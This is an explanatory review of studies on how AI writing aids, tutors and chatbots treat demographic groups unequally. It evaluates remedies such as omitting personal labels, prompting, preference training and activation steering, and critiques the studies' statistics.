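An assistant that treats all its users alike can still serve some of them better. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half, chosen at random, got inline suggestions from GPT-4o, whose prompt did not mention the writer's nationality. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

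Suggestions reduced the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Indians relied on the suggestions more, with 53% of their final text coming from the model compared with 42% for Americans.

According to the paper's abstract, Americans gained more from the suggestions than Indians did. This claim is based on productivity per suggestion, which is a person's total writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. That measure can fall as people accept more suggestions, even if each one helps equally. For example, if someone writes 20 words a minute unaided and each accepted suggestion adds 2, their score is 26/3, or 8.7, with three suggestions and 30/5, or 6, with five. Indians accepted more suggestions, so their lower score doesn't show that each one helped them less. Indians also edited or deleted an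 accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, which is better evidence of a poor fit, though the gap is small.

The evidence for a change in style is more convincing. Indian and American essays had an average similarity in meaning of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indian writing. A classifier that guessed the writer's country from the leave request was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them, so the suggestions changed more than which foods people mentioned, such as pizza instead of biryani. Grammar correction doesn't explain the change either, since errors did not fall more among Indians than among Americans.

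One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The effect on the choice of topic is less certain. Thirteen of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 who had them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

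It is harder to say whether this left Indian writers worse off. Some may want an email to an international employer to sound American, and Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants whether they liked the result or test how readers received it. But Indian writers who wanted to describe their own festival in their own way had to work against the tool, which Americans mostly did not have to do.

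### What people learn

The largest estimate of harm to students comes from a trial of an AI tutor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total. Half of the instructors added a study assistant to their course websites, based on GPT-4o and drawing on materials they had chosen.

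Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated 0.90 standard deviations less in online discussions, quizzes and other course activities. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation college students as for others. The tutor's effects showed limited differences between most other groups.

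These results show an unequal outcome, but they do not show that the tutor's text was biased. The trial compared outcomes with and without the tutor, so it could not test whether first-generation students got different answers, or whether different answers would have changed their grades. Even if the tutor gave everyone identical explanations, it could have hurt first-generation students most by drawing everyone away from quizzes and discussions, which these students may depend on more because they have fewer people to ask at home. Worse answers could produce the same gap in grades but would require a different remedy.

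The size of the loss is uncertain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. If the tutor had affected only its users, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would mean a loss of about two per user, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to near the bottom. That is hard to believe. Either the tutor changed courses in some other way, or much of the difference came from the instructors. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could shift the result considerably. The figure for first-generation students comes from the same comparison, so it is also uncertain.

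Other tutors have done better. *One Click Away*, a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that Khanmigo, set to coach instead of giving answers, raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the tutor in a comparable mode. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes a third study, of about 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who regularly used a maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Goblins can talk with pupils in Spanish and six other languages, and it appeared to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, whom such software often fails to engage. But the study did not randomly assign pupils to use Goblins, so the keener ones may simply have used it more.

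### What people feel

Audits of emotional support usually score the wording of a reply. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), 116 Americans instead rated replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight much smaller models.

Raters who were not white gave Claude an average score of 3.81, compared with 3.53 from white raters. Several other models showed a gap in the same direction, but none of these differences was significant. Only about 40 of the raters were not white, too few to rule out a real difference or to examine any one racial group. The agreement between models is only weak evidence of a real difference, because the same people rated all of them and a few generous raters would raise every score.

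Men and women gave practically the same ratings. People over 60 rated Llama 3.2 3B slightly higher than younger people did (3.66 versus 3.51, p = 0.004). A gap that small could not be so significant with 116 independent observations, so the team apparently treated each person's many ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty.

All of these raters judged the same replies, so the study tests whether groups respond differently to the same text, not whether a chatbot writes colder replies to some groups. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's distress, and a person seeking help might react quite differently.

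Stereotypes could also affect how well people perform. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) cites an experiment in which Asian-American women did better in a maths test after reading text that reminded them of their Asian identity, and worse after reading text that reminded them of their gender. A tutor that keeps mentioning a pupil's background might have a similar effect. But the text in that experiment did not come from a chatbot, and the paper presents the risk as a subject for future research.

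### A trial that would link text to outcomes

To connect skewed text to harm, researchers would have to randomise the text and keep everything else about the tool the same. The feedback tools that take labels from school records offer a practical case. Every pupil would use the same tool, but for a random half the model would receive the pupil's label, and for the other half it would not. For each group g, the effect of tailoring is

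effect(g) = average outcome with the label − average outcome without it,

and the effect on inequality between groups A and B is effect(A) − effect(B). If A did worse than B by the same amount in both versions, the label would not be the cause, however large the gap.

The researchers would need to compare the comments pupils received, record whether pupils read and acted on them, and have teachers who don't know the pupil's group or version mark the revised essay. A later essay written without AI would show whether the pupil had learned anything. Asking pupils which feedback they prefer would be a poor substitute for these measurements. Baumler and Daumé cite experiments in which people preferred gender-biased recommendations of college subjects and careers to debiased ones, and the students with the biased assistant did not notice its bias.

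Such a trial would have to be large. With the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in one group takes about 390 pupils using each version, or 780 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups' effects takes about 780 pupils for each combination of group and version, or more than 3,100 in all. If the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils, they would need even more, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

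A trial that gives children feedback the researchers expect to be worse would be hard to justify. A company that already sends its model labels describing users could avoid this by leaving the labels out for a random half of them, so that nobody in the trial would get more skewed text than they already do.

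## Attempts to reduce the skew

The simplest remedy is to leave the demographic label out of the prompt. A designer can also tell the model to ignore the user's demographic group, or filter the memories it uses. Developers can retrain the model or alter its internal activity while it generates text. Researchers have tested all five approaches, mostly on small or outdated models.

### Leaving out personal data

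An app can drop fields such as race or income before it builds the prompt. When a question has nothing to do with the user, this does little harm and often helps. Most of the models that Fang and colleagues tested, for example, scored higher on emotional understanding without a user profile.

Removing a demographic field doesn't hide a user's group if the model can infer it from something else. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the labels in their tutoring test with first names, the quality of physics teaching still varied with the name. An app can delete names too, but it has to pass on the user's question, and the question's wording and subject also contain cues. Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to show that food and hobbies alone could lead a model to infer a user's race. An app could first rewrite every message in plain standard English, but the subject would remain, and rewriting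 can itself change the answer. Small changes of tone altered the medical advice that several models gave.

Some personal facts also make an answer safer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 48 questions about health and money that contained no personal details. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients at three levels of vulnerability, based on things like debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm and the answer's safeguards.

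Without a client profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5 ("safe"). When it had one, it rated the same answers 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable clients and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. The same advice can be riskier for some people than for others. For example, putting every spare pound towards a debt may suit someone with savings but leave someone else unable to pay for medicine.

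The team then added one, three or five facts about the client, such as income or debt, to each question. Safety scores rose from 3 to almost 4 for the most vulnerable clients and hardly changed for the least vulnerable. The study only tested adding facts, but the results suggest that an app that removed them would give less safe advice to the most vulnerable clients.

No expert checked the judge's ratings. A judge told that a client is vulnerable may mark down any answer, so the drop from 5 to 3 is uncertain. The rise from 3 to almost 4 is more reliable, because the judge had the client's profile for both ratings.

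Kempermann and colleagues also asked professionals to rank 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and asked regular users of language models to rank the same facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. On average, the two groups' top fives had 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance. People may behave differently when they write to a chatbot, but the overlap suggests that an app could get most of what it needs by asking users, without inferring anything from their demographic group.

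### Tailoring to evidence instead of labels

A tutor can likewise rely on evidence of what a pupil knows. Three wrong answers in a row are a much better guide to whether someone understands fractions than family income is. In the counselling study described earlier, adding grades and attendance greatly reduced the effect of social class, even though the class label was still included. Khanmigo also gave away fewer answers when it had an estimate of the pupil's mastery.

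These results favour tailoring to demonstrated knowledge, but neither study compared it directly with tailoring to a demographic label. Such a test would give some pupils lessons based on their group and others lessons based on their work, and measure what both learned. Tailoring to knowledge also requires more data about each pupil, so the tutor would have to ask a new pupil a few questions before it could adapt.

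### Instructions to ignore identity

If personal data has to stay in the prompt, a designer can tell the model to disregard it. In their test of game characters, Shi and colleagues added two principles to every prompt: that no class, race, age or nationality is rare, and that such traits are irrelevant to trading, sharing and competing and should not influence decisions. The table shows the average fairness scores, where 100 would mean the model treated every character identically.

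| Model | Trading | Sharing | Competing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with the principles | 80.6 | 97.6 | 72.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the principles | 93.1 | 93.0 | 77.8 | 88.0 |

The overall gains of 5.7 and 2.1 points are small. Most of the improvement came from sharing, where an equal split is the obvious answer. Neither model improved at trading, and DeepSeek's discounts became less equal between age groups, as its score fell from 82.1 to 71.6. DeepSeek's new score for competing is about what random choices would produce, so it is unclear how much bias remains there.

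Some of the gain may also come from the change in wording itself. When the team paraphrased the game instructions without changing their meaning, DeepSeek's scores varied by up to 10%.

The paper calls this remedy chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means getting a model to reason step by step. But the added text contains no steps to follow, and the original trading prompt already called for a brief analysis, so the result is better evidence about the effect of instructions than about the effect of reasoning.

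Evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. Fang and colleagues report that models with a reasoning mode were less biased than their standard versions. But they also found that in the reasoning behind wrong answers, most models used the user's profile and often gave it too much weight. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had one of the largest gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged users.

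OpenAI's instruction to acknowledge a profile only when it is directly relevant may have been more effective. It could help explain why Eloundou and colleagues found fewer harmful stereotypes when the user's name came from a profile than from memory, although the two also present the name differently.

In medicine, the review by Omar and colleagues found that 7 of 24 studies had tried a remedy, and that six of the seven reported smaller disparities. Four of the seven used prompting:

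- One got more varied patient cases from GPT-3.5 by splitting the request into parts and revising the prompt repeatedly.
- One reduced bias in GPT-3.5 by supplying context and removing ambiguity.
- One used themed prompts to identify and reduce gender and racial bias in GPT-3.
- One adapted prompts to patients' demographic details. The review lists its result as a possible age bias in advice on urgent care, which is not a reduction.

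The other three studies applied debiasing algorithms to older BERT-type models, which researchers mostly use to classify text. The review's summary gives no effect sizes, and successful remedies are probably more likely to be published. Six successes out of seven is therefore a poor guide to how often prompting would work in a health tool.

### Choosing which memories to use

Telling a model to ignore everything about the user would defeat the purpose of memory. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tried to make models use only the memories that suit a request. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. The model has to decide whether to ignore a preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. For instance, a taste for music with a strong beat should not affect the answer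 when the user asks for something to fall asleep to.

People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5 7B 6%, although the models were prompted to check whether each preference applied.

The team's remedy, RP-Reasoner, is a procedure based on Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, memories) ∝ P(request | intent, memories) × P(intent | memories).

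In practice, the model estimates rankings instead of exact probabilities:

1. It lists several things the user might want, each of which uses the memories differently.
2. For each one, it imagines how the user would have phrased the request, and ranks the options by how closely this matches the actual words.
3. It ranks the options again by how plausible they are given the memories alone.
4. It adds the two ranks and answers according to the option with the lowest total.

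Someone who wanted loud dance music at bedtime would probably not have asked for help falling asleep, so the second step counts against that option even if the memories support it.

When a prompt contained several preferences, RP-Reasoner reduced the average severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative prompt. On failures from a large commercial assistant, it raised the share of replies that used every memory correctly from 48% with an ordinary prompt to 73%. A simple reminder to check relevance lowered that share to 13%, so a plausible instruction can make replies worse. The paper states that RP-Reasoner resolved about 80% of the commercial failures, but the ordinary prompt already handled nearly half of them, so the improvement is smaller than that figure suggests.

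The procedure takes more computing time because the model has to work through several options before it answers. The model also occasionally fails to use a preference that would have helped.

RPEval measures whether a memory is relevant, not whether mistakes fall more heavily on one demographic group, so these results don't show that the procedure reduces demographic skew. It could plausibly do so, since a model that ignores irrelevant memories would also ignore a user's income when the question is about somebody else's feelings. But the third step could introduce stereotypes, because the model has to guess what a person with these memories would want. Researchers could test this by running the procedure on prompts whose memories differ only in the user's demographic group.

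### Training on preferred answers

Developers can also train a model to disregard irrelevant personal details. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. It does this by minimising

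loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]).

P is an answer's probability in the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability in the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. At the start, the two copies give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63.

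To create training examples, Fang and colleagues paired 5,000 general questions with random user profiles and generated five answers to each. For three of the five, the prompt included an instruction to check the profile and acknowledge that it was irrelevant. A model then judged the answers. Preferred answers had to be correct, unaffected by the profile and explicit that it was irrelevant. Rejected answers were all wrong, and some also showed bias from the profile. After further filtering, the team trained two small models on 500 examples.

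| Measure | Gemma 2 2B before | Gemma 2 2B after | Qwen3 1.7B before | Qwen3 1.7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of advantaged users (points) | 5.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Emotional understanding with a profile (%) | 53.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| General knowledge (%) | 55.7 | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.4 |
| Following instructions (%) | 59.5 | 55.4 | 60.9 | 58.8 |

Both gaps shrank, but Gemma went from favouring advantaged users to favouring disadvantaged ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these gaps, and Qwen's was already so small that its fall could easily be chance. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Since the rejected answers were always wrong, the examples rewarded being accurate as well as ignoring the profile, which may explain why both models gained nearly 7 points in general knowledge.

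Both models became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points. Because every preferred answer treated the profile as irrelevant, training might also teach a model to dismiss a profile when it matters. A model trained this way would need a separate test on questions where the user's situation changes the right answer, such as whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy.

OpenAI's name study tested much larger models. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes became less frequent after reinforcement learning in every selected task, from writing rap songs to reviewing legal documents. The final rate was about 0.21 times the earlier one, so a task with stereotypes in 5% of pairs would fall to about 1%.

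This is a large reduction, but reinforcement learning changes many things at once, and the team notes that other changes at this stage of training may have contributed. Part of it may come from better answers, since a correct answer to a sum leaves little room for stereotypes. The comparison also doesn't measure whether users lost anything, such as useful personal detail.

Training a model for a purpose other than reducing bias can reduce some gaps and enlarge others. TutorRL was made by training Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for good teaching. The table compares the two models in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The figures are average effect sizes, ignoring direction. The first five rows average over four demographic traits, and the last three over five measures of teaching.

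| Gap | Subject | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections | Chemistry | 0.159 | 0.104 |
| Tone of corrections | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Giving away the answer | Chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Recognising mistakes | Maths | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Recognising mistakes | Physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| First language | Maths | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| First language | Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
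| First language | Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed bias instead of removing it. The smaller gaps in tone fit this conclusion, but the larger gaps in recognising mistakes may partly be a statistical artefact. If training made the tutor more consistent, more pairs of conversations would be tied, which would raise the average effect size expected by chance. The increase for first language is more convincing because it occurred in all three subjects, but first language is only one of four traits, and in physics the gaps for the other three shrank. A company that retrains its tutor would therefore need to repeat the whole audit, even if the new training is unrelated to demographic groups.

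### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's activity while it generates text, without retraining it. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with the weights from the probes they had trained to detect the user's group. Suppose a user says he is a man and then asks about stereotypically female hobbies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the probe's list of weights for the stated group, w(male).
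2. Multiply every weight by a strength N, which was 200 for Gemma.
3. Add the result to the model's activity h at a chosen set of layers: h′ = h + N × w(male).
4. Let the model continue generating text from the altered activity.

The probe's score for a group is w · h + b, so at each of these layers the addition raises the score for "male" by N × (w(male) · w(male)), which is always positive. In a toy example where the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, let h be (2, 1), w(male) be (0.1, 0.3), w(female) be (0.3, 0.1) and both constants be zero. The score is 0.5 for "male" and 0.7 for "female", so the probe predicts "female". With N set to 10, adding N × w(male) to h gives h′ = (3, 4). The scores become 1.5 and 1.3, and the probe predicts "male".

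That calculation guarantees a change in the probe's score but not in the generated text, so the team also tested the models' answers. After conversations whose topics clashed with the user's stated identity, they asked for advice or stories in which the user's group was relevant. For men who had discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only the stated gender rose from 46% to 81%. For women who had discussed stereotypically male topics, OLMo's share rose from 26% to 92%. Gemma also stopped describing men as women and women as men, which it had done in 8% to 9% of answers.

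Llama's answers already reflected stated identities well, so steering had less room to improve them and sometimes made them worse. For Hispanic users, the share of answers that mentioned only their stated group fell by 9 to 14 percentage points. The paper also reports that every model gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of steered conversations, but its detailed results show only 53% and 55% for non-binary users of Llama.

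Steering mostly failed for users who had not stated an identity. When the team steered towards the probes' "no information" class, the answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often. After stereotypically Black topics, for example, the share of OLMo's answers with such mentions rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. This may be because adding the weights for "no information" doesn't remove what the model has inferred from the topics. The failure is a serious limitation because many users never state their group.

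Too much steering also damages the text. With the steering strength N at 200, Gemma wrote a coherent story about a man who enjoys gardening. At 500, the story contained nonsense such as an armchair called his "working son", and at the highest strength it was just one repeated phrase.

Even successful steering makes a model mention the user's group more often. That is useful when someone asks for books about people from their background, but in most conversations it would be better not to bring up the subject. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies usually don't have when they use another firm's model over the internet.

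### When a correction goes too far

After preference training, Gemma's accuracy gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.3 points but reversed, so advantaged users now got the less accurate answers. This is overcorrection, in which a remedy creates a new skew. A tester who recorded only the size of the gap would have reported an improvement and missed the reversal.

The overcorrection may be larger in stories about work, because recent models cast mostly women in many occupations while keeping the stereotyped ranking of jobs. Mickel and colleagues, cited by Finkley and colleagues, found that including more women did not remove differences in how models described women and men.

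A remedy can also suppress differences that should exist. Blanket instructions to be unbiased mostly had this effect in the tests of difference awareness. Eloundou and colleagues make a similar point with the extreme example of a chatbot that never responds and so has no name bias.

Neutral language can leave a group out across many stories, even if calling a bear "it" seems fair in any one of them. In the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, more than half of the animals had no gender and hardly any were female. The team suspects that developers encouraged neutral wording to prevent bias. If so, it made the male bias less obvious without correcting it.

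The team recommends training models to distribute genders more evenly. The stories had 9,673 male animals and 513 female ones. An even split would give 5,093 of each, about ten times the current number of females, without changing the neutral stories. A story app could get a similar result without retraining by picking the hero's gender at random and adding it to the prompt whenever the user hasn't specified one. But stating a gender can introduce other stereotypes, such as the gardens and flowers in stories for daughters, so the developer would have to compare the plots as well as the pronoun counts.
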